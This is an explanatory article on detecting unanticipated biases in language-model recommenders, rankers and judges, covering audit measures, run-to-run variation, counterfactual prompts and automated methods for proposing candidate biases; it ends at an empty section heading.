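# Detecting biases in language model recommendations and rankings that nobody anticipated

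## What an unanticipated bias is

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Companies increasingly use these models to choose what people see. Amazon uses one in its shopping assistant, Rufus, and the video companies ByteDance and Kuaishou have built them into their recommenders. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, distinguishes language models that produce the recommendations themselves from those that support an older recommender, for instance by turning product descriptions into numbers it can use.

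An unanticipated bias is a systematic effect on a model's choices from an attribute that was not on the auditor's list when the audit began. Older recommenders work mostly from identification numbers, using records of which users clicked on which items. A language model reads the item itself, so length, tone, spelling, brand name and any other property of the text can affect its choice. Most tests for bias still start from a list of attributes, although nobody can list every such property in advance.

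### How a language model ranks

The simplest method is to score one item at a time. A search engine can show the model a query and a passage and ask whether the passage answers the query, yes or no. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025), a study of document ranking, uses a prompt of this kind. Hiring tools can work the same way. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues gave models one résumé and one job description and asked whether to interview the candidate.

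A model can also compare items in pairs, for example by choosing which of two passages is more relevant to a query. Repeated comparisons then produce a ranking.

Or the model receives a whole candidate pool, the set of items it must rank or choose from. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, gave models 100 posts from Twitter/X and asked for the top ten, a top-k selection with k equal to 10. Engineers sometimes split a long pool into batches. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, drew ten documents at a time from 100 and had the model mark the relevant ones. An item's chance of being selected then depends partly on the other items in its batch. In their example, the question is what sea otters do for kelp forests. A passage on the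 damage done by sea urchins is plainly relevant when the batch also has a passage explaining that otters keep urchins in check, but a model may pass over it without that second passage.

Finally, a model can name items from memory, without a pool to choose from. For example, a shopper asks for a hiking jacket and the model lists up to five brands. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with web search switched off. Auditors face an extra problem here, because the output doesn't show which brands the model left out. To identify the missing brands, Malthouse and colleagues first had to compile their own list of competitors, largely from market data.

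### Bias and unfairness

The technical literature often uses "bias" more neutrally than everyday speech, where the word is an accusation. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. By that definition, a ranker needs bias to be useful, because it has to treat relevant items differently from irrelevant ones. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly use the word for a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of an attribute. Many studies can show only that an attribute and a choice are correlated, so a workable descriptive definition has to be slightly wider. It counts as a bias any systematic shift in choices that an attribute causes or accompanies, whether or not the shift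 is unfair.

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) treats bias as a fact about a system and fairness as a judgement of the system by some moral, legal or ethical standard. A system can therefore be biased but fair, or unbiased but unfair, and ISO/IEC gives an example of each. A university that hires mostly people with the relevant qualifications is biased towards them, but most people would call that fair as long as the definition of "relevant" does not itself discriminate. A policy of rejecting every applicant has no bias, but it would still be unfair to the qualified applicants.

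Separating the two questions is useful because they need different evidence. An experiment can show that a model's choices shift with a person's age, and people can agree on that result even if they disagree about whether the shift is wrong. The experiment can't settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on the task. Age is generally a bad reason to turn down a job applicant, but it can be a good reason to choose one medical treatment over another.

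### Harm to users and harm to providers

A recommendation affects the people who receive it and the people whose goods, posts or applications compete for a place in it. In *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe fairness to users in terms of whether one group gets worse recommendations than another. Fairness to items and their providers concerns exposure, meaning how often people see the items.

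A brand can lose all its exposure in model recommendations. Malthouse and colleagues asked six models, among them GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, for hiking jacket brands, 40 times each. L.L.Bean, a large American outdoor brand, appeared in none of the 240 lists. The researchers then wrote 20 requests from imaginary shoppers, including a teacher who wanted something tough, waterproof and affordable for field trips. L.L.Bean appeared in 5.4% of those lists. When they added language from the company's marketing to the request, the figure rose to 88.5%. So the models had information about the brand but seldom recommended it in response to ordinary requests. The company clearly loses exposure. The teacher may lose as well, but the study did not measure whether an L.L.Bean jacket would have suited the teacher better than the jackets on the list.

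Sometimes a bias harms only the providers. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash recommend from sets of ten skincare products with the same rating, price, number of reviews and description. One product has a real brand name and the other nine have invented ones. A model indifferent to the name would recommend each product about 10% of the time. If a model recommends the real brand far more often, the shopper is no worse off on any listed specification, but the other nine sellers lose sales because of a brand name. An audit that checked only the quality of the recommendations would miss this bias.

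### What the usual audit can find

The standard method is to change one detail about a person and compare the model's outputs. For example, an auditor writes two versions of a request for film recommendations, one saying the user is a woman and the other saying the user is a man, and compares the two lists. With résumés, the change can be as small as replacing "Neil" with "Neila". Two versions that differ only in the attribute being tested are called a counterfactual pair.

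A common measure of overlap between two lists is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items they share by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of ten with eight items in common contain twelve distinct items, so the index is 8/12, or about 0.67. Ma and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't prove unfairness, because the two groups receiving the lists may want different things. Some newer audits therefore estimate how much each group benefits from its list instead of measuring overlap.

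The method is sound for the attribute being tested, but each pair holds everything else fixed, including whatever the auditor has not thought of. If a model marks down résumés written in an informal style, it will mark down Neil's and Neila's alike. The gap between them will stay at zero, and the auditor will correctly find no gender bias. The comparisons will therefore miss the preference for formal writing, even though it affects every decision in the data. Adding pairs that vary race, age or religion will reveal only the effects of those attributes. ISO/IEC notes that systems tend to have several sources of bias at once, and that a search for one is unlikely to uncover all of them.

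The lists also focus more on biases that affect users. Ma and colleagues found that researchers had rarely studied social bias on the provider side, and they attributed this to the scarcity of data on the protected attributes of sellers and authors.

### Kruspe's statement of the problem

Kruspe (2024) made the complaint about lists early and explicitly in *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models*, published that April, which argued that research concentrated on familiar biases and overlooked others. Test sets centred on gender, race and religion, and they were easy to recognise. Given items from StereoSet, a collection of test sentences about stereotypes, ChatGPT would immediately point out that the prompt concerned bias. Kruspe expected the more troublesome biases to be subtler and to appear in tasks that seem unrelated to fairness.

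Kruspe, for example, asked ChatGPT to write a story about the careers of two friends, one tall and one short. Alex, the tall one, becomes a firefighter who rises through the ranks and carries out daring rescues. Sam, the short one, becomes a primary school teacher who is kind and good with children who feel overlooked. Hardly anyone tests for height bias. Kruspe thought that direct questions about tall and short people would not have revealed this association, and that it could lead to unfair decisions if the same model screened job applicants.

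This is weak evidence because it is one story from one prompt, and the prompt practically leads the model to make height matter. The story also calls Sam "petite" and gives him a heartwarming smile. Such words are more often applied to women, so a single output can't show whether the model associates the classroom with his height or with those words. The story also doesn't show how the model would treat résumés. It does illustrate how an unanticipated bias can be obvious to someone who has read the output, even though it wasn't on the checklist beforehand.

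Kruspe suggested using a model's uncertainty and explanations of its outputs to look for unanticipated biases, but tested neither idea. She also thought full automation impossible, since someone has to decide which influences count as a problem. Two years later, Arcuschin and colleagues had automated the search and the testing, but people still have to judge whether a detected influence is inappropriate.

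### Three ways to miss a bias

The simplest kind of unanticipated bias involves an attribute that nobody listed, such as height. Another example is writing formality, which Arcuschin and colleagues detected with their automated search after an earlier manual analysis had not covered it. Brand names also count if an auditor's checklist covers only attributes of people.

An auditor can also list the right attribute but expect the wrong effect. Someone who worries about discrimination against women might test only whether women do worse. In hiring experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, the significant gender effects that the models left out of their stated reasoning favoured women. For example, the acceptance rate of Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model from Google, was 5 percentage points lower when the résumé signalled a man. A test that checked only whether women did worse would have missed this bias.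 The direction of a bias can also depend on the prompt. Pagan and colleagues found that the age group that a ranking favoured could change with the kind of post the prompt asked for.

An audit can also miss a bias against people with a particular combination of characteristics. Ekstrand and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that an employer could deny Black women promotions that it gave to Black men and White women, and that the women had difficulty proving their case because the rules considered one characteristic at a time. Suppose a model selects 30% of Black men, 30% of White women, 10% of Black women and 10% of White men, from groups of equal size. It then selects 20% of men and 20% of women, and 20% of Black candidates and 20% of White candidates. An auditor who checks gender and race separately finds no disparity, even though Black women are one-third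 as likely to be selected as Black men.

In the remaining case, the auditor lists the right attribute and correctly predicts the direction of the bias, but looks for it in the wrong place. Age is on most lists. Pagan and colleagues found that authors aged 65 and over gained visibility when the models were given only the text of posts, in part because the models favoured news and social issues, which older authors write about more. Topic here is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a group without naming it. Adding each author's age and other characteristics to the text and engagement figures changed the selections comparatively little. An audit that only stated ages and compared the results could easily have missed the bias. ISO/IEC describes the same mechanism in hiring. A résumé screener that rewards years of continuous service puts people who took time off to care for relatives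 at a disadvantage, even though the form doesn't record caring responsibilities.

### Unanticipated by whom

"Unanticipated" describes what an auditor knew, not how the model works. Someone returning to work after years of caring for a parent could have predicted what the résumé screener would do, even though its designers could not. Bias related to writing formality was a discovery in 2026. Once the next auditor adds it to the list of biases to test for, it is no longer unanticipated, but the model behaves exactly as before. A claim to have found a new bias is therefore hard to assess unless the auditor publishes the list that the audit started from.

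An unanticipated bias is different from an unverbalised bias, the subject of Arcuschin and colleagues' paper. A bias is unverbalised when an attribute shifts a model's decisions but is rarely cited in its written reasoning. The two often overlap, but a bias can be one without the other. When deciding on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. This bias was unverbalised but foreseeable, because religion is on every standard checklist. Spanish language ability was missing from the earlier manual analysis of the same hiring task, but six of the seven models openly cited it as a reason, so anyone who read their reasoning could have added it to the list.

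To look for unanticipated biases, an auditor first picks a measure and something to compare it with, then collects candidate concepts, which are attributes that might matter and that nobody has tested yet. The auditor tests each candidate with an experiment that changes only that attribute, or with a statistical analysis of many rankings. For the candidates that the tests support, the auditor works out how large the effect is, when it appears and how it works. If any of this relies on labels that a language model wrote, such as guesses at an author's politics, the auditor also has to check whether those labels are reliable enough for that use.

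## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

Before looking for the cause of a bias, an auditor has to decide which part of the model's output to record. In a yes-or-no task such as screening résumés, auditors usually record the share of candidates the model accepts. Acceptance rates are easy to compare, but they don't reflect changes too small to flip a decision. For a ranking, the auditor can record an item's exact rank, whether it made the top k, or the whole list. Exact rank is awkward because an item the model leaves out doesn't have one.

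The choice of measure can change an audit's result. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, from German and American locations, and repeated each request 50 times. Two answers to the same request put different items first 32% of the time. In about four in ten of those cases, both items appeared in both lists, so an auditor who recorded only which items appeared would have seen no change in either item.

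An auditor who doesn't yet know what kind of bias to look for should save the whole ranked list and the pool of candidates it came from. The auditor can later use these to calculate the simpler measures and to examine features, such as price or length, that seemed irrelevant at the start.

### Comparing two lists

Many studies of recommendations compare whole lists using measures that *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted from older work. Let A be the list under test, B the list to compare it with, and K the length of both.

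Jaccard(A, B) = shared items ÷ distinct items across both lists

SERP(A, B) = sum of (K − r + 1) over the shared items ÷ [K(K + 1)/2], where r is an item's rank in A

PRAG(A, B) = matching pairs ÷ [K(K − 1)/2]

SERP gives a shared item K points if it comes first in A and one point if it comes last, then divides the sum by the maximum possible. PRAG compares the order of each pair of items in A with their order in B. A pair matches if the item ranked higher in A also appears in B and ranks above the other one there. An item missing from B counts as ranked below everything in B. Identical lists score 1 on all three measures.

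If two top-10 lists share seven items, their Jaccard index is 7/13, or 0.54, wherever those items rank, while the other scores depend on their positions.

| A's three unshared items | Order of the seven shared items | Jaccard | SERP | PRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 8 to 10 | Same in both lists | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Ranks 1 to 3 | Same in both lists | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Ranks 8 to 10 | Reversed | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

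Reversing the order of the shared items doesn't change SERP, which depends only on the positions they occupy as a group. PRAG does depend on order, but a PRAG of 0.47 could mean either that new items took the top places or that the old items were returned in reverse order.

SERP and PRAG scores can also change when A and B are swapped. If A's unshared items are at the bottom of A and B's are at the top of B, SERP is 0.89 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), a framework for testing bias in particular uses of language models, computes the scores in both directions and keeps the lower one. Rank-biased overlap gives the same score in either order. It compares the top item of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, with most weight on the first few comparisons. *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (2025) used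 it to compare ten runs of the same request for apps.

Auditors should check that their code gives identical lists a score of 1, because published figures don't always fit the published formulas. For one gender group in music, Zhang and colleagues report a Jaccard index of 0.78 and a SERP score of 0.25. Under the definition of SERP above, top-20 lists with that much overlap would score at least 0.7.

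A similarity score also doesn't measure which kinds of items a model favours. Replacing one war film with another lowers the score as much as replacing a war film with a romance. To find out what the model favours, the auditor also has to count something about the items, such as how many are war films.

### Running the same prompt again

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and an assistant with web search may retrieve different pages each time, so the same request can produce different lists. Suppose an auditor makes a man's request twice and the two ten-item lists share eight items, a Jaccard index of 8/12, or 0.67. The lists for the man and a woman share seven items, an index of 7/13, or 0.54. Much of the difference between the man's and woman's lists would have occurred without any change of gender, so only the 0.13 drop in the index is evidence that gender matters.

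Busch-Geertsema and colleagues give a formula for this comparison, which they used for search engines but which works equally well for users:

P = ½(s_AA + s_BB) − s_AB

Here s_AA is the average similarity between repeated runs for user A, s_BB is the same for user B, and s_AB is the average similarity between A's lists and B's. If the similarity index between repeated runs is 0.67 for both users, P is 0.13. But if the woman's lists vary more and typically share only six items with each other, her index is 6/14, or 0.43. The average for the two users then falls to 0.55 and P to 0.01. Because this almost eliminates the apparent gender effect, the auditor has to repeat both users' requests.

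Answers to the same request vary widely in real systems. In *Ask Again*, two such answers had an average Jaccard index of 0.60. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found an overlap of 0.35 between the brands that two AI providers recommended, and compared it with 0.50 to 0.61 for repeated runs of a single model. Comparing it with a perfect score of 1 would have made the gap between providers look several times larger than it was.

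The number of runs an audit needs depends on what it measures. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested how often a small sample of runs identified the item that came first most often across all 50 runs. When that item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, eight runs almost always found it. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs found it about half the time, and 25 runs found it about 60% of the time. In close cases, it is better to report how often each item came first than to name a winner.

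The same caution applies to a single item's chance of making the list. If an item appears in about half of 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 17 percentage points either side. Thirty runs of one prompt would be too few to detect the five-point gender effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B, so auditors combine results from many prompts. They should also avoid treating every pair of lists as a separate observation, because ten runs make 45 pairs and each run appears in nine of them. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues therefore calculated uncertainty across prompts.

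Borrowing a figure for ordinary variation from another study is risky. *Ask Again* found that about two-thirds of the differences in stability came from the individual prompt, and less than 5% from topic, engine and country combined. Prompts written by the researchers also gave more stable results than prompts from existing collections, so an audit that tests only prompts its own researchers wrote may underestimate ordinary variation.

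### Changing the wording

Adding "I am a woman" to a request reveals the user's gender but also changes the wording, which can change a list by itself. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), Jack, Lehman and colleagues at the company Unusual tested the effect of wording on GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both using web search. Repeating the same prompt gave recommendations with a Jaccard index of 0.50 to 0.61. Trivial edits, such as changing "best CRM" (customer relationship management software) to "top CRM", reduced the index to 0.29.

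The gap is approximate because the repeated prompts and the reworded ones came from different sets, but it is still large enough to matter. An overlap of 0.35 is well below the overlap between repeated runs, but slightly above the overlap after a trivial rewording. An auditor who compared it only with repeated runs could mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of gender.

One solution is to write several neutral versions of each request and measure how much the resulting lists differ. Another is to compare "I am a woman" with "I am a man", so that both prompts have the same form. The auditor should also keep the candidate pool the same and control its order, since an item's position in the prompt can affect its chances of being recommended.

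### Comparing with a neutral user

The comparison list can come from a user who states no attribute or a different one. *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness* (2024) adds the option of comparing recommendations with a target distribution chosen in advance, such as equal shares of several genres. It warns that the choice of reference affects how fair a system appears.

Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, used a neutral user as the baseline. A cold start is a request from someone about whom the system has no history. The researchers asked each model to choose and rank 20 items from a catalogue of 500 films, songs or colleges. They gave no description of the neutral user and described each other user by one attribute, such as "a girl" or "a German". They tested Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and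 three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, averaging over five random seeds. Their scores are 1 minus the similarity to the neutral user's list, so higher scores mean greater change.

| Model and measure | Colleges | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 1 − Jaccard | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 1 − Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 1 − PRAG | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 1 − PRAG | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

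A score of 0.55 on the Jaccard row corresponds to about 12 shared items out of 20, and 0.27 to about 17. These scores don't show how much of the change the attributes caused, because Andre and colleagues did not compare neutral lists with each other. Five neutral lists would have given ten pairs to compare. Noise clearly affected some scores. Llama sometimes repeated the same song, which the researchers thought had inflated its results. The smallest Gemma model had the highest Jaccard and PRAG scores for films and music, which they attributed to its difficulty in following the instructions.

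Their counts of particular kinds of film are more informative. Action films made up 35.0% of Gemma 3 4B's list for the neutral user, 40.5% for "a boy" (about eight films) and 14.8% for "a girl" (about three). The shares were 32.0% for "a male" and 18.0% for "a female". Changing "boy" to "male" moved the share by 8.5 points, which gives a rough idea of how much wording matters, and both gender gaps are larger than that.

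Comparing recommendations with those for a neutral user can also hide a bias. Gemma 3 12B gave the neutral user 91.3% Western films, compared with 94.0% for "an American" and 22.0% for "a Japanese". Measured by distance from the neutral list, the American's recommendations look almost unbiased and the Japanese user's look heavily biased. This measure misses any preference for Western films that is already in the neutral list. An auditor could detect that preference by comparing the list with the catalogue, though the catalogue's own Western share may be high because it consists of top-rated films from IMDb.

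Zhang and colleagues instead measured how similar each group's list was to the neutral list, then took the gap between the most and least similar groups as the unfairness score. ChatGPT's film lists for users from different countries had Jaccard indices between 0.38 and 0.57 with the neutral list, a gap of 0.19. But a model that changed every group's list drastically but equally would score zero. The method also treats resemblance to the neutral list as an advantage, although a user might prefer a different list.

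### Details that reveal the user indirectly

In *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) gave an early definition that centres on the choice of comparison. They called a bias unintended when recommendations shift systematically after a change in the request that is unrelated to the user's preferences. They trained a restaurant recommender on reviews, using BERT, a language model from before the chatbot era. They then changed incidental details in requests such as "Can you make a restaurant reservation for Alice?" and recorded the price and category of the top 20 restaurants.

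Names associated with Black people led to recommendations of cheaper restaurants than names associated with White people. Men's names led to more recommendations of places that served alcohol. Mentioning a visit to a law office or synagogue raised the average price of the recommended restaurants compared with mentioning a convenience store or mosque. The definition fits a friend's name well, because the name gives no information about what the user wants to eat. The definition is harder to apply to a law office, because a visit there is arguably a clue to the diner's budget.

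The way people write can also reveal something about them. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) asked for restaurants using ten questions in each of Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English. They repeated the questions with 20 random samples of restaurants. Each sample contained 100 restaurants tagged as American and 100 tagged as Indian, listed by name only, and the model had to choose 20. A model unbiased between the cuisines would pick about ten of each.

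Llama 3.1 70B recommended on average 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the question mixed Hindi and English than when it was in Southern American English, and 3.8 more when it was in Indian English. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with differences of 2.5 and 2.1. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended 3.1 more for Indian English but did not respond the same way to the mixed language. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were the least sensitive to dialect. The 120B version showed no significant effect, and the 20B version recommended fewer Indian restaurants for the mixed language than for American English.

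Using ten questions per dialect makes it less likely that one odd phrase produced the result. But the researchers drew a new sample of restaurants for each dialect, so the models chose from different pools. Random sampling should even out the differences over hundreds of requests, but reusing the same pools would have made the comparison more precise. The researchers also discarded any response that did not contain exactly 20 names, which could distort the results if some dialects led to more of these responses than others.

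### When a different list is a better list

A changed list of recommendations may be proper personalisation, as Ma and colleagues pointed out. For example, people who mix Hindi and English may like Indian food more than the average American diner does, and may welcome the extra suggestions. Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024) raised this objection to Zhang and colleagues' method in *CFaiRLLM*.

Their remedy is to check the recommendations against what each user liked. They split each user's history by date, built a profile from the earlier part and withheld the later part from the model. They then requested one list with the user's gender or age and a neutral list without it, kept only the items that were among the user's later favourites, and compared what was left. In one of their illustrations, a woman's film list changes when her gender is included but fits her taste no worse, so they call the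 result fair. In another, a teenage girl's list closely resembles the neutral one but contains none of the films she liked, whereas the neutral list contains two. They call that unfair, even though the two lists would score as similar.

Deldjoo and Di Noia tested the method on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini with 150 users from a film dataset and 150 from a music dataset. They concluded that it generally showed less unfairness than comparing whole lists, but their results support this only weakly. When they built film profiles from users' top-rated films, the Jaccard index between the neutral and gendered lists was 0.676 for men and 0.613 for women. After they removed the items users had not liked, the indices were 0.068 and 0.053. The gap shrank from 0.064 to 0.015, but the scores had fallen almost to zero because so few recommendations were hits. As a percentage of the men's score, the gap grew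 from 9% to 22%.

The comparison can also show a difference between two lists that serve the user equally well. If each list contains two films the user likes, but not the same two, the Jaccard index is zero. Comparing the number of liked films in each list would avoid this.

Often there is no history to check recommendations against, because the users are new or, as in most audits, invented. Venkateswaran and colleagues, for example, had questions in three dialects but no record of any diner's tastes. Even a real history is incomplete, so recommending a film that someone would have loved but never came across counts as a miss. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the history. If a service has shown women mostly romances for years, their viewing records will make more romances look like good personalisation.

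Without histories, an auditor can still judge whether a difference is acceptable for the task. *Bring Your Own Prompts* exempts cases where recommendations may legitimately differ, such as products made for one gender. It also exempts prompts that don't mention a protected attribute. That second exemption looks too broad, given how much some models inferred from dialect.

Another option is to state the preference in the request. When Andre and colleagues described users as action film fans, Gemma 3 12B's lists differed less from the neutral list for many attributes. Part of that drop may have occurred because the lists drew on the same action films. A sharper test would count the action films in each list. If a girl who asks for them still gets fewer than a boy who makes the same request, a difference in taste is a poor explanation for the gap.

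## Proposing candidate biases from inputs, outputs and errors

An auditor who has saved a model's rankings still needs ideas about what might have influenced them. Outsiders can usually see only a commercial model's inputs and outputs. People can suggest candidate concepts after reading a few hundred examples, but a language model can now do much of that reading. Researchers who study image classifiers developed similar methods earlier. For instance, they grouped the pictures a classifier got wrong and looked for a shared feature, such as a snowy background.

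### Candidates from the inputs

The most direct approach is to show a language model some of the task's inputs and ask it what might sway a decision. Arcuschin and colleagues did this for hiring, loans and university admissions. They first turned every input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then sorted the inputs into ten clusters using k-means, an algorithm that starts with ten provisional centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. They took three inputs from each cluster, or 30 from each dataset of 1,336 to 2,500 inputs.

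Clustering makes it harder to overlook an unusual kind of input. If 3% of loan applications come from retired farmers, a random sample of 30 has a 40% chance of including none. If those applications form one of ten clusters, a sample that takes three applications from each cluster will include three from retired farmers. But embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so applications that share only a quirk of spelling or layout may be scattered across all ten clusters.

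The researchers gave the sampled inputs to o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI. They prompted it to imagine a biased or malicious person making the decision and to list the attributes that could influence that person, including ones the text only implies. o3 first had to list the parts of the input, so that each suggestion had some basis in the text. The suggestions also had to be general, such as an applicant's age group rather than the exact age of 52. For each attribute, o3 wrote one edit that would strengthen it and one that would weaken it.

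o3 proposed 260 candidates for hiring, 256 for loans and 131 for admissions. Other models then removed duplicates and discarded candidates whose edits changed something besides the intended attribute, which left 90, 152 and 79. In hiring, the check on edits removed 167 candidates, almost two-thirds of the total. Some of those attributes may well influence decisions, but the pipeline drops them because it can't vary them cleanly.

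o3 never saw the answers of the target model, the one under audit. This keeps the suggestions separate from the evidence. Suppose the target rejects four of the 30 sampled résumés, and all four happen to mention volunteering. A proposing model that saw the decisions would probably suggest volunteering, and a test that reused those résumés would count the coincidence as support. Testing on fresh inputs would largely solve that problem, but hiding the answers has another advantage here. Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for unverbalised biases, and the target's written reasoning would have drawn o3 towards the influences it does mention. One list of candidates could also serve all seven target models.

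The drawback is that o3 had no direct evidence of what the target does. If a model rejected nearly everyone who had worked for one small firm, someone looking at the decisions might notice, but o3 would have no reason to propose the firm's name. The prompt's instruction to pay special attention to factors that shouldn't matter, such as protected attributes, may narrow the search further by steering o3 back towards the familiar checklist. An auditor who wants other kinds of candidates can rewrite that instruction.

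Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to recommendations if auditors replaced the yes-or-no decision with another measurement, such as how often a given attribute appears in the output. The sampling would also have to change, because a single product description doesn't show whether the product is the cheapest in its pool or the only one from a known brand. The proposing model would need whole pools as input.

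### Candidates from a judge's errors

Another approach starts from decisions that went wrong. Researchers often use language models as judges, which read two answers to a question and choose the better one. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, describe a method that uses a judge's mistakes to expand a short list of known biases. A second model, the teacher, does most of the work. Each round has six steps:

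1. For each question, the teacher rewrites the worse answer to appeal to a bias drawn at random from the list. It has to leave the final conclusion unchanged.
2. The judge chooses between the better answer and the rewritten one, and gives its reasons.
3. The researchers keep the cases in which the judge chose wrongly and ask it to explain those choices in more detail.
4. The teacher reads each explanation and decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake. If so, it names and defines the bias.
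5. The teacher merges similar biases, and the researchers drop any that are already on the list.
6. The researchers test each remaining candidate on a separate set of questions and add those that pass to the list.

The process stops after four rounds, or earlier if a round adds nothing. The seven biases on the starting list concerned length, position, appeals to authority, the names of well-known models, emotional tone, labels such as "polished by experts", and a tendency to overlook bad reasoning behind a correct conclusion.

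The teacher was Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba. For the first five steps, Lai and colleagues used RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For the last step they used JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. A candidate bias b passes if it satisfies a simple rule:

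Err(wrong answers rewritten to show b) > Err(original wrong answers)

Err is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong answer, so random guessing would give 50%. The judges were seven small open models from 2024 and 2025. The last column below is each judge's average error rate across the biases that passed for that judge.

| Judge | Biases that passed | Original error rate | Error rate with biases added |
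|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| InternLM3 8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points on average. Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers kept only biases that increased errors on JudgeBench and then reported the increase on the same questions.

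The rule is also very lenient, with no minimum effect size and no significance test. For Qwen3 8B, "elaboration bias", a preference for more detailed answers, raised the error rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, which is hard to dismiss. But "moral licensing" also passed with an error rate of 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. The error rate on the original answers varied about as much between rounds, from 36.6% to 37.1%.

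Any rewriting by a strong model might make a wrong answer more persuasive, whichever bias it was supposed to show, so a neutral rewrite would have been a useful comparison. Lai and colleagues did use RewardBench to check whether longer answers explained the errors. Rewriting raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate was 27.9% when they cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length. For Mistral, the figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Because some increase remained, they concluded that length was not the main cause, but most of the increase had disappeared. Cutting off the end of an answer can make it less convincing for other reasons, so the check doesn't settle how much of the effect was due to length.

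They also checked whether rewriting had accidentally turned wrong answers into right ones. The share of pairs whose two answers agreed rose from 6.6% to 8.5%. This 1.9-point increase is too small to explain a ten-point effect, but it could easily explain a half-point one.

The number of biases on each list also needs caution. Qwen3 8B's 14 include length bias, which was already on the starting list, and both "educational value bias" and "educational bias". Another, "numerical bias", is defined partly as a tendency to make arithmetic mistakes, which isn't a preference for any attribute of an answer. Qwen2.5 1.5B has the longest list, but the model was close to guessing before anyone rewrote the answers, so the teacher may have been explaining choices that were largely random. The lists are still useful sources of candidates, including preferences for formal language, novelty and answers that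 match the source text word for word, all of which an auditor could test in a ranker.

In another experiment, Lai and colleagues started from five social biases, including gender and race stereotypes, and ran one round with three of the judges. The new biases mostly concerned detail, complexity and familiarity, which the researchers took as a sign that social biases have little influence on judges. This is weak evidence, because the teacher's instructions covered only cognitive biases and almost half of RewardBench consists of reasoning tasks, where gender and race rarely come up.

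### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. Using ten biases found in Qwen2.5 1.5B, they rewrote the wrong answer in each JudgeBench pair ten times, which gave 6,200 new pairs. They kept the 1,341 that Qwen3 32B got wrong with the answers in either order. Human annotators then removed 163 pairs whose two answers were equivalent, leaving 1,178.

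| Judge | Error rate on JudgeBench | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The rates do not estimate how often these models fail in ordinary use, because the test included only pairs on which another model had already erred. That filter would also favour questions that were already difficult, so the biases may not explain the whole increase. Still, the results suggest that auditors can look for candidate biases cheaply in a small model and then test them in a larger one. Lai and colleagues had used small models for discovery because running the whole process on commercial models would have cost too much.

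### From judges to rankers

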